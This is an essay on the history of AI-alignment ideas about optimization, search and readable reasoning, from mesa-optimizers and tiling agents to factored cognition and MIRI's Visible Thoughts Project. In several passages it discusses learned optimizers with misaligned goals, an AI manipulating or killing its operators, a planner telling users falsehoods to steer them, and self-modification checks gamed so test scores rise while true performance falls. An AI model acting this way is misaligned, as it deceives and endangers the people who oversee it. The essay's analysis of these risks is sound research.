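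If a language model writes a 3,000-word reasoning trace before answering, the trace takes computing time and so affects the model's efficiency. The model's optimization power, measured in bits, depends only on how good the answer is. Measuring power therefore gave theorists no reason to consider reasoning traces, though a theory of efficient optimization would have given them some.

### Flint's definition by robust convergence

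*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint looked at how reliably the system reaches a result, whereas Yudkowsky looked at how improbable the result was.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0, works out which direction would reduce the error, takes a small step that way and repeats. If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, it corrects the new number and eventually prints the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

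A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though only weakly, since a small fence would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over fences makes the system more robust. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that has escaped.

This definition classifies the animals in the cave differently. If someone moves the beetle to another fork, it still gets out by following the draught. If someone moves the caver, the list of ten turns no longer works, and the caver has to work out a new one. A stored plan alone is therefore less robust than a good reflex. Shakey could recover from accidents because STRIPS wrote a plan and PLANEX kept checking which parts of it still applied.

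Flint thought that some optimizing systems have no separate part that does the optimizing. A tree grows back after somebody cuts it down, but no one part of it optimizes the rest. But he did describe a property close to having a stored goal, which he called retargetability. Changing a few memory cells in a robot can make it carry a vase to a different place, whereas making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

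Flint's definition fits poorly with programs that don't approach an answer gradually. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving one equation has no sequence of guesses to disturb, but most people would say that it optimizes. Like Yudkowsky's measure, the definition also applies to systems that have no thoughts.

### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), published a year before Flint's essay, defines an optimizer by what happens inside it. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Planning programs are among the paper's examples. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. By the same reasoning, the caver is an optimizer and the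 beetle isn't, because the search happened during its ancestors' evolution.

MIRI supported this work, and Garrabrant was one of the five authors. So people close to agent foundations were bringing two features of the explicit planner, the stored goal and the search, back into the theory.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is about trained neural networks. Training searches through possible settings of a network's internal numbers, and it might produce a network that runs its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word it gives as the opposite of "meta". The network's objective can differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

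That is why they didn't define optimizers by behaviour. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained that a network with an internal objective and one with a collection of rules of thumb might behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards. Filan suggested that behaviour might be easier to predict, since training mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger agreed that it is easier, but answered that selection for behaviour can't explain why training produces one of two networks that behave alike. The explanation has to come from the kinds of internal structure that training favours.

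Hubinger and colleagues still used Yudkowsky's bits to work out when training would favour search. Optimization can happen during training, which tunes the network's habits, or while the network is running, when it can search for an answer to the problem in front of it. Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total and the network faces *N* kinds of problem, each needing a completely different strategy. Building a network that can apply *x* bits of search uses up *f(x)* bits of training. The remaining training is divided among the *N* problems, while the search is available in full for each one. The total for each problem is therefore:

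```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose training supplies 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 20 of those bits to build.

| | 10 kinds of problem | 100 kinds of problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All training goes into habits (x = 0) | 100 bits each | 10 bits each |
| All training goes into search (x = 50) | 50 bits each | 50 bits each |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, habits work better than search when there are few kinds of problem, but search works better once there are more than 20. They called the model's assumptions questionable, but it gives a reason why an AI trained on very varied tasks might become something like a planner without anyone designing it to.

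They gave two other reasons that apply well to today's language models. A system that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a search, which makes internal search more likely to develop. Their example was a recurrent network, which passes numbers from one step to the next. A language model's scratchpad does something similar with words. They also thought that a system trained on data produced by people might benefit from modelling those people, and could then reuse its model of human judgment to make its own decisions. They used both reasons to predict search inside the network, although the reasons also bear on written reasoning.

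In a footnote, they admitted that they didn't know whether search was necessary or sufficient for the behaviour that worried them, which was pursuing a coherent but unsafe objective.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who had worked with Garrabrant on embedded agency, thought the new definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he distinguished two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries options, gets a score for each and picks one. A control process gets only one attempt, and each action affects what it can do next. A computer looking for good neural network settings is selecting, while a heat-seeking missile is controlling because it can't fly several routes and keep the best.

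Optimization power is easier to measure for selection, because the options and their scores are available to compare. The missile takes only one path, so an observer has to decide which other paths it might have taken and what would have happened on them. If its goal isn't stored anywhere, the observer has to infer that too.

Demski roughly ordered some examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap senses nothing. A thermostat corrects one temperature, and a plant is like a very complicated thermostat with no apparent target stored inside. A guided missile may have a simple model of the world, but it probably steers by formula rather than by search. A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move through an internal selection process. Only the chess program clearly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.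 Demski thought that systems start to resemble agents before that point, and that a system could powerfully pursue the wrong goal without planning.

An internal search can compare options only within the system's model of the world, which may be wrong. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) illustrates this with the task of finding the heaviest rock in a pile. One way is to compare the rocks directly on a balance. Another is to record each rock's weight in a spreadsheet and look for the largest number, which can go wrong if the scale drifts, someone corrupts the data or nobody can match the largest number to its rock. STRIPS could fail in a similar way because it searched a list of statements about rooms.

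Demski did not claim to have found a sharp boundary between selection and control. Even a good search has to behave like a controller, because each option it examines uses computing time it can't get back. A model writing a reasoning trace is also hard to classify. It can abandon one approach and try another, as a selector would, but it can't erase what it has written, and every word affects the ones that follow.

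### The search for plans that work

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed these questions in a chatroom with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. MIRI deliberately published the logs raw, so they are more a record of how the two men argued than a source of finished definitions.

Ngo asked whether a system that only writes plans for humans to read would be safer than one that carries them out. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this would help. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans. If it can find a plan that reliably brings about a very difficult result, it has searched through possible futures for actions that lead there. Those actions may be equally dangerous whether a machine performs them or a person reads the plan and types the email.

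Ngo then suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system made sense and might be somewhat safer. But he argued that it would become dangerous, without any other change, if someone gave it a description of the real world as its next hypothetical.

He compared a dangerous AI to a broken time machine that doesn't think and just produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If building machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search will find it. He told Ngo that it was useful to see that "in some sense it is the search itself that is dangerous", rather than the details of how the planning works.

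Ngo wondered how broad this notion of search was, and asked whether it covered writing a poem one line at a time while thinking only a few words ahead. The poem may end up very good even though the poet never considered many complete poems. Ngo also brought up Demski's distinction. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, then moved on to the time machine without addressing the distinction.

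His discussion of cats shows how little explicit planning he required of an optimizer. When a cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain may change, and it uses the changed parts next time. The cat as a whole finds movements that catch mice, even though someone who inspected each neuron might not find a search in any of them. He thought humans have spaceships and cats don't partly because humans do more explicit searching.

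This argument restored only part of the explicit-planner picture. Search was central to it, but a cat or a time machine could carry out the search without a stored goal or a list of steps. Ngo objected that how a system works could still matter a great deal for AIs only somewhat more capable than humans. For example, training might produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that if the AI was designing nanotechnology, spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would be enough to kill them.

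Yudkowsky did make one prediction that depended on how particular machines search. He doubted that the first AI with general human-level abilities would look much like GPT-3, partly because there was no way to run GPT-3 "at a greater search depth", whereas DeepMind's MuZero can search more deeply when given more computing power. Developers can now do something similar with reasoning models by letting them write for longer before they answer. Yudkowsky was right about GPT-3's limitation, but he did not suggest that longer written reasoning might overcome it.

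### Four marks and six ideas of optimization

The table shows which marks of an explicit planner a system must have to fit each idea. A system may have others as well.

| Idea | Stored goal | Stored plan | Step-by-step search | Readable contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimization power (2008) | No, an observer can infer the preferences | No | No | No |
| Robust convergence (Flint) | No | No | No | No |
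| Selection (Demski) | A way to score options, which may be outside the system | No | Yes | No |
| Control (Demski) | No | No | No | No |
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Search for plans that work (Yudkowsky, 2021) | No | No, though its actions must work as a plan would | No, a time machine would do | No |

The last column is the same throughout, even for internal search. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN, a game-playing system that searches a tree of possible futures, as one example of a neural network that optimizes. A person can draw the tree, but each position in it is a set of numbers that the network has learned to use, with no label like INROOM(BOX1, R2). Programmers built the search into TreeQN and knew where to find it. If training had produced a similar search by itself, Hubinger and colleagues expected that researchers would have trouble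 telling whether it was there, partly because they understood so little of what happens inside neural networks.

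## Agents that search for proofs and reason in limited time

Five years after proposing a measure of optimization that ignores how a system reasons, Yudkowsky was studying agents that act only after proving that the action meets their goal. He and Marcello Herreshoff wanted to know how an AI could rewrite itself many times and still pursue its original goal. Goertzel had doubted in 2002 that an AI could do this. In their model, building a successor counts as an action, so it requires the same proof. They called such systems tiling agents because each one approves a successor much like itself and the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper in 2013, credits two MIRI workshops with refining the work.

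### Why the agent can't trust its successor

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the reservoir from overflowing. It has a proof system, T, a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Before it moves a gate, it must find a proof in T that the move is safe.

The AI now designs a faster successor with the same goal, the same proof system and the same rule. The successor will face floods that nobody has foreseen, so the old AI can't check its moves one by one. It needs a general argument:

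1. The successor moves a gate only if T proves that the move is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every move the successor makes is safe.

The first line follows from the successor's code. The old AI has to prove the second line inside T, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, even though the old AI already relies on T for everything it does.

Let □P mean "T proves P". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI safety* that the condition concerns what T can prove about itself, not what people outside it believe. T can therefore prove "if T proves that opening gate 3 is safe, then it is safe" only when it can already prove that opening gate 3 is safe. If T could prove □P → P for every statement P, it would also prove every statement, including that 1 = 2. The old AI can trust its successor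 only on moves that the old AI could have approved itself, so it gains little from building a better one.

The theorem has a short proof. Assume that T proves □P → P. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then P", which logicians can construct in any system that handles ordinary arithmetic.

1. If T proves S, it can also check that proof, so it proves □S. But S is the statement □S → P, so T then proves P as well. T can follow this argument, so it proves □S → □P.
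2. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □S → P.
3. That statement is S, so T has now proved S.
4. T can check the proof it has just completed, which gives □S. By step 2, P follows.

One way around the obstacle is to give the old AI a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses only T. But each successor must use a weaker system than the AI before it, so if the first AI starts with a hundred layers of such axioms, they run out after a hundred generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but did not consider the underlying problem solved.

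Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite danger, the procrastination paradox, in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Agents that trust their future selves without a reason can put off a task forever. If the dam has a crack that needs mending some day, the AI can leave the repair to its future self every day and never do it.

The obstacle also affects models of agency other than MIRI's. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences like S. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of those logics.

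### Trust without knowing the steps

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes the Vingean principle from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Under this principle, a good theory must let an agent trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a driver who plans a route to a new city but leaves details such as each footstep to a future self who will know more.

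Demski and colleagues replaced proof with probability, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximize expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. The proof that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself is only a few lines long. It assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, so any behaviour the agent could reach by rewriting itself would have the same payoff without the rewriting.

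They found this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once hardly reasons about its later self. The theorem became easy to prove once the model no longer included deliberation over time.

A second version decides one step at a time, but its expectations about its own choices can lead it to a worse result. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. The theorem for this version has to assume that such situations don't arise, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

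AI agents now propose changes to their own code and prompts, and developers use automated checks to accept or reject them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no check that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They consider an update that runs the check on itself, then works badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. An agent that accepts an update only if it finds a proof of improvement within a fixed search will make its mistakes by rejecting good updates.

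A check can meet a weaker standard if it only has to judge performance on tests of limited length. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score while lowering the true score. Goertzel had worried about a similar drift, but he expected an AI's declining judgment to cause it, not the limits of a test.

### FairBot

The theorem that stops the dam's AI from trusting its successor can also help two programs cooperate. Suppose each program can read the other's source code before they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector).

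A simple program for this game, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This is safe but fragile, since two CliqueBots written in different programming languages will defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot looks for a proof, in a standard axiom system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise.

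FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program cooperates (provided that the axioms prove only true things). The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots, F1 and F2, meet, as each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the statement that F1 cooperates with F2, and B the statement that F2 cooperates with F1.

1. F1's code cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A.
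2. F2's code cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B.
3. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

Both programs find the proofs they need, cooperate and get 3 points. Neither has to simulate the other, which would start an endless loop. The same reasoning doesn't lead them to defect, because FairBot defects by default and needs a proof only to cooperate.

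FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 points when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator, which gets it 5 points.

A practical program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version that considers only proofs up to a length *k*. An earlier theorem shows that this version cooperates with its copy once *k* is large enough. This may be surprising, because a proof of cooperation would seem to need an endless chain of claims about what each program proves about the other, and without a proof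 the program defects. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this kind of game in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Levine lists how large *k* has to be as an open problem.

FairBot reasons explicitly before it acts, but the theory hardly describes its reasoning. Barasz and colleagues found it untidy to prove things about actual search programs, so they mostly worked with formulas that depend only on whether a proof exists, a substitution they called a "bait-and-switch". In Duclaux and colleagues' version, the search reports success exactly when a short enough proof exists, so a program would make the same choice whether it tried proofs in alphabetical order or started with the most promising ones.

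### Confidence before a proof

FairBot either has a proof or doesn't, but a reasoner with limited time also needs to know how confident to be while it is still looking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program but hasn't run it is uncertain about the result, even though settling it requires no further observation of the world.

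Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents 70% confidence. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and traders bet on sentences before it gets to them.

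Suppose a share in some conjecture costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50 cents. A trader who buys both for 80 cents is then sure to get $1, without knowing what the conjecture is about. If the market repeats this mistake forever, the trader's profits grow without limit. Another trader can profit from a price that keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents by buying low and selling high.

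A market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (roughly, in a reasonable time) can have unlimited possible gains while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition. It combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which the large trader would gain almost nothing by trading.

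Many good habits of reasoning follow from that one condition. The prices eventually settle and become consistent with each other. If no quick method can predict the distant digits of π, the market learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one of them is a 7. It also learns to recognize patterns among provable statements long before the slower process proves them.

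The algorithm can learn all this, including how its sentences are related, when the sentences are identified only by number. Its input might mark sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 as true without indicating what either is about. The sentences have none of the suggestive names that Yudkowsky disliked in classical AI.

None of this is a train of thought. Each day, the algorithm produces a list of sentences and prices, with no explanation of how the market reached each price. The order in which theorems arrive can affect the prices along the way, but the theory gives no guidance on which order to use. A person who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) can't direct the algorithm to focus on it.

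Garrabrant and colleagues listed pursuing particular questions efficiently among the things a good reasoner should do, and traced the idea back to 1967. They acknowledged this gap in their own work, saying that their algorithm did nothing like "thinking about what to think about", and suggested that another program might direct the work and consult a logical inductor for advice. This counts against the idea that agent foundations studied only agents with unlimited time. But they left open which facts a reasoner should work on next, and someone could answer that question without asking whether the reasoner writes anything down.

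"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. The algorithm is extremely slow, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run.

### Reasoners smaller than their world

*Embedded Agency* brought these problems together. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is "playing real life". Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in it. AIXI is in Alexei's position, since it computes outside its environment. Emmy is part of her world and made of the same material. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it, let alone a model of every way it might be.

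This is why limited reasoning became central. Emmy might know the laws of physics and still be unable to work out most of their consequences, so she needs something like logical induction. She may learn so much that she can't predict what her future self will do, which is the tiling problem. Other agents may be able to predict her, as in the games FairBot plays. And if she searches for good solutions, she may create a subsystem with goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues studied this danger and called such subsystems mesa-optimizers.

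An agent that reasons about itself can fail even at choosing between $5 and $10. In one example, a program knows its own code and gets whichever sum it chooses. It spends a long time looking for a proof that one choice pays more than the other. It takes the $5 if the first such proof it finds is of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it finds no proof that either choice pays more, it takes the $10.

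If such a proof exists, the program finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the program did not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The program can prove this about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and it therefore takes the $5.

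The order of the search can matter. A program that tries short proofs first may take the $10, because the sensible proof is very short in a simple world. But if someone makes the world harder to predict without changing what it does, the sensible proof gets longer, and the program may find the bad one first. Demski and Garrabrant thus had a case in which two agents with the same axioms and goal act differently because they think of things in a different order.

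In a passage about models that describe the world in terms of tables and chairs instead of atoms, *Embedded Agency* also notes that people overseeing an AI would want its model to consist of parts they can understand. It doesn't develop this idea into a theory of readable reasoning.

### Proofs and plans

The dam's AI has two marks of an explicit planner, a stored goal and a search. Its goal is a formula, as in STRIPS, which also used a theorem prover. But STRIPS used its proofs to find a list of actions for the robot to follow. The AI's proof is a series of statements ordered by what follows from what, and once the AI has opened a gate, it can discard the proof without affecting what it does next. It could store a plan and prove that the whole plan works, but the definition doesn't require a plan, and the Vingean principle is a reason not to fix every step in advance.

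Its reasoning is readable in a limited sense. A logician can check each line of a formal proof, but a proof found by brute force might have millions of lines and no obvious overall idea. FairBot is even less of a planner, because its code contains no goal, and nothing in it represents 3 points as better than 1. A logical inductor doesn't act at all, so it has no actions to plan.

The dam's AI and FairBot would be better called "explicit reasoners." They are the best evidence that agent foundations still included machines that work through steps before they act. But a finished proof is a poor guide to deliberation in progress, because it contains only the steps that worked. Newell and Simon's transcripts and today's reasoning traces also contain false starts. A proof-searching agent must also try many things that fail, but under the theory it has no reason to record them.

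## What alignment writers said about readable plans and thoughts

From 2012 on, alongside the research on proof-searching agents, several people who worked on or debated AI safety asked whether anyone would be able to read an advanced AI's plans or thoughts. They mostly proposed building readable AI or doubted that it would help, and seldom tried to predict whether advanced AI would be readable.

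### A tool that shows its plan

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend donating to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that MIRI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

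Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the user the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky granted that someone could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as to any behaviour, but pointed out that no such function drives the program.

A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then performs that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky thought people should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to work as a tool by default. It would offer "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning and predictions", and nobody would have to fear deliberate deception, because the program would have no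 goal that deception could serve. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why.

Karnofsky had sketched a program close to an explicit planner for the investor Jaan Tallinn, in a discussion that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates to 2011. The program would turn the user's request into a scoring rule, predict the result of every possible action and report the best action in a form that people can follow. He expected readable plans because existing software already produced them. His sketch required only the report to be readable, so the calculation behind it could take any form.

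Yudkowsky replied that the word "report" hid much of the difficulty. Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation is based on a tree of billions of positions. A more capable machine might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might be unable to check even how the protein would fold. Designers could try scoring plans by how well people understand them, but they would then have to define understanding mathematically. If they scored plans only by how good people would find the final result, the machine might tell its users something false because believing it would lead them to that result.

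He also doubted that one simple method of prediction and search would be enough. Researchers took about 30 years to show that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. Nobody can find such solutions by ordinary planning, so the researchers had to study the puzzle's structure and invent a different way of searching. A machine that planned better than humanity would have to make such inventions itself, and its search would be much harder to follow than a comparison of routes.

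Yudkowsky added that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture, for example, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said the usual progression at work is to write a program that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Developers have since turned chatbots into agents in much the same way.

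Karnofsky thought it would be fairly easy to explain a plan, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard. But both treated the explanation as something the machine would produce after it had found the plan, and neither considered a machine that searched for a plan by writing sentences.

### Thinking split into questions

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on logic and later on FairBot, proposed making readable steps part of the thinking itself. In January 2016 he described a person called Hugh who can consult a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh can therefore hand part of a hard question to a copy of himself, who can hand part of that to another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

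Christiano thought HCH was the best precise description anyone had of what a person would conclude after enough careful thought. No real machine can imitate Hugh perfectly, so he also described versions in which a learning program predicts what a person would say after consulting that same program. Such a system can't be more capable than the program doing the predicting, and he didn't know whether it would be as capable. He also thought a more guarded Hugh would be less likely to go wrong but would get less done.

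HCH leaves open which questions people can split into sub-questions. Ought (2018), a nonprofit with Christiano on its board, studied this under the name "factored cognition". Each question gets a workspace, where one person can write notes, ask sub-questions and reply. Different people answer the sub-questions in their own workspaces, and nobody spends more than, say, 15 minutes on a workspace. Each person sees only their question and the answers to their own sub-questions.

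Here is an invented example about a town that has to move people without cars to a shelter 60 km away.

```
Can 30 buses move everyone without a car in 24 hours?
  How many people have no car?
    How many people live in the town?          50,000
    What share of them have no car?            20%
    Answer: 50,000 × 0.2 = 10,000
  How many people can one bus move in 24 hours?
    How long is 60 km and back at 40 km/h?     3 hours
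    How many passengers fit on a bus?          50
    Answer: 24 / 3 = 8 trips, and 8 × 50 = 400
  Answer: 30 × 400 = 12,000, so yes
```

The person who works out the driving time doesn't need to know about the evacuation. Someone who reads the whole tree can see that nobody asked how long it takes to get on and off the bus. If that adds an hour to each round trip, each bus makes only six trips and moves 300 people, so the 30 buses move 9,000 and the answer changes to no.

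The sub-questions play much the same part as subgoals in STRIPS, and Ought said it was trying to succeed where old-fashioned AI had failed. The main advantage of its approach was that it allowed calculations too long for anyone to finish. For example, people might define the meaning of a sentence through the meanings of every possible pair of phrases in it. A neural network would learn from recorded workspaces and eventually imitate the result of a whole branch of the tree in one step.

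That plan limits how readable the finished system would be. Human-approved steps would define the right answer and supply the training data, but the network might skip most of them when it ran. Ought needed it to skip them for the method to be practical.

Ought also didn't know how much thinking people could divide in this way. Its hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student reaches that problem after weeks of solving easier ones and developing intuitions. A large group of people who each have 15 minutes would have to write all of that down in some form and pass it on.

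None of this was a forecast that AI would reason in words. In 2018 Ought described the dominant approach as training agents to succeed at tasks in complex environments, and considered its own approach neglected. Ought's later tutorial, *Factored Cognition*, contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps, with outcome-based systems, in which training depends only on the final result. Today's reasoning models don't fit neatly into either category, because their steps are readable but their training mostly rewards correct answers.

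### Players who got GPT-3 to think aloud

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Some of the first people to find that it did better when it wrote out its steps were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types what a character does and the language model continues the story. The oldest GPT-3 entries in the writer Gwern Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* are screenshots from 4chan's video-game board. In one, players discover the effect while talking to Holo, a wise wolf from a series of Japanese novels. Another shows arithmetic worked out in a scene with Lilly, a character from a visual novel.

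A user called kleptid wrote two posts dated 17 July 2020. Another user, blixt, recommended getting GPT-3 to add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

An arithmetic problem shows why this might help. If a character has to give the answer to 17 × 24 immediately, the model must produce 408 with very little computation. If the character first works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, the model only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. The fictional setting may also have helped, because a story about a clever character explaining a calculation will naturally continue with the explanation.

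Written steps weren't new in machine learning. The directory also lists a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues on solving algebra problems by generating a rationale for each answer. The players discovered that a general language model could do something similar without special training.

EleutherAI, a research group that started online, connected the trick to Christiano's work. Its researchers got GPT-3 to solve arithmetic problems it couldn't otherwise do by splitting them into parts, and presented this as preliminary evidence that factored cognition could work in real models. They chose arithmetic partly because examples are easy to generate and partly because GPT-3 was so bad at it. The test was rather favourable, though, because people already know how to break a long sum into short ones.

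### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI began working privately on readable thoughts in mid-2021. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to train a language model to write down its thoughts while it told a story. Soares thought this might also make models more capable, and MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first. MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021 and asked the public for help because the work was going too slowly, other groups were publishing similar results, and Soares expected any gain in ability to be modest.

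MIRI hypothesized that developers could make language models more understandable "by training them to produce visible thoughts". It chose text adventures because models were already good at writing English paragraphs and an introspective author can describe how a story comes about. The model would play the dungeon master, inventing the world and responding to the player. Its operators would see its thoughts, but the player would not.

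Soares gave an example in which zombies are attacking a school of magic. The player hears a shout and asks a roommate, Lior, what it was. Before Lior answers, the dungeon master works out what each character knows. The shout came from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just found a zombie. Lior recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to burn something down. Lior then says he hopes nobody sets the school on fire.

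Those thoughts have to come first because they are meant to shape the story rather than explain it afterwards. MIRI hoped that an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was going. The operators could also change a thought, for instance so that Lior knows about the zombie, and see whether the model changed Lior's reply to match.

MIRI wanted ten complete stories, or runs, and then about 100 more. Each run would have around 1,000 steps. In a step, the dungeon master thinks, tells the player what is happening, reads the player's action and describes the outcome, and can add more thoughts in between. The thoughts would average 250 words a step, compared with about 50 for the text the player reads. In its instructions to authors, MIRI distinguished thoughts about events inside the story from thoughts about the storytelling, such as whether the player needs a new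 clue. Authors also marked facts to remember.

They could include another kind of thought, in curly brackets, for when the dungeon master notices that the story has no obvious way forward and the dungeon master needs to back up and rethink. That would leave a written record of a false start.

MIRI estimated that a run would contain about 300,000 words and take a skilled author two months. A hundred runs would total 30 million words and take about 20 years of work. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for the next hundred, a total of $1.2 million. It planned to use the finished dataset to retrain a model such as GPT-3 in two modes, one to write the next thought and the other to use that thought to write the next piece of the story.

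Many researchers' alignment proposals relied on AIs having thoughts that people could interpret, but Soares wrote that he personally did not have "much hope in plans such as these". He and Yudkowsky still wanted evidence about whether modern systems could reason through readable steps at all. He thought GPT-3 might be completely unable to use the data, but that a later model might manage it. He also hoped the project would help MIRI find people who could run large projects, because MIRI was short of them.

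In September 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that there was no way to run GPT-3 at a greater search depth. This seems at odds with MIRI's project, which by then had already been trying to give a language model a place to think before it wrote. But MIRI wanted the thinking to be readable, and Soares expected the project to bring better plots and fewer contradictions, not deeper search.

Readers of the announcement soon found its main weakness, which was that a model might learn to write plausible thoughts and plausible stories by unrelated methods, so that the thoughts revealed nothing about how it produced the story. Human authors might also think of a good scene first and make up the reasoning later. One reader suggested having one person write the thoughts and another continue the story from them, with no other communication between the two. Others thought that shorter passages would be cheaper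 and more varied, or that MIRI could pay authors to annotate existing books.

In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial run, which earned its author $5,320 for 266 steps. That same month Wei and colleagues published their work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which they got useful written reasoning out of large models by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. A reader linked to it under the announcement. The result made 20 years of specially written thoughts look much less necessary, although a model that reasons well about school mathematics might still need help with the thoughts behind a story.

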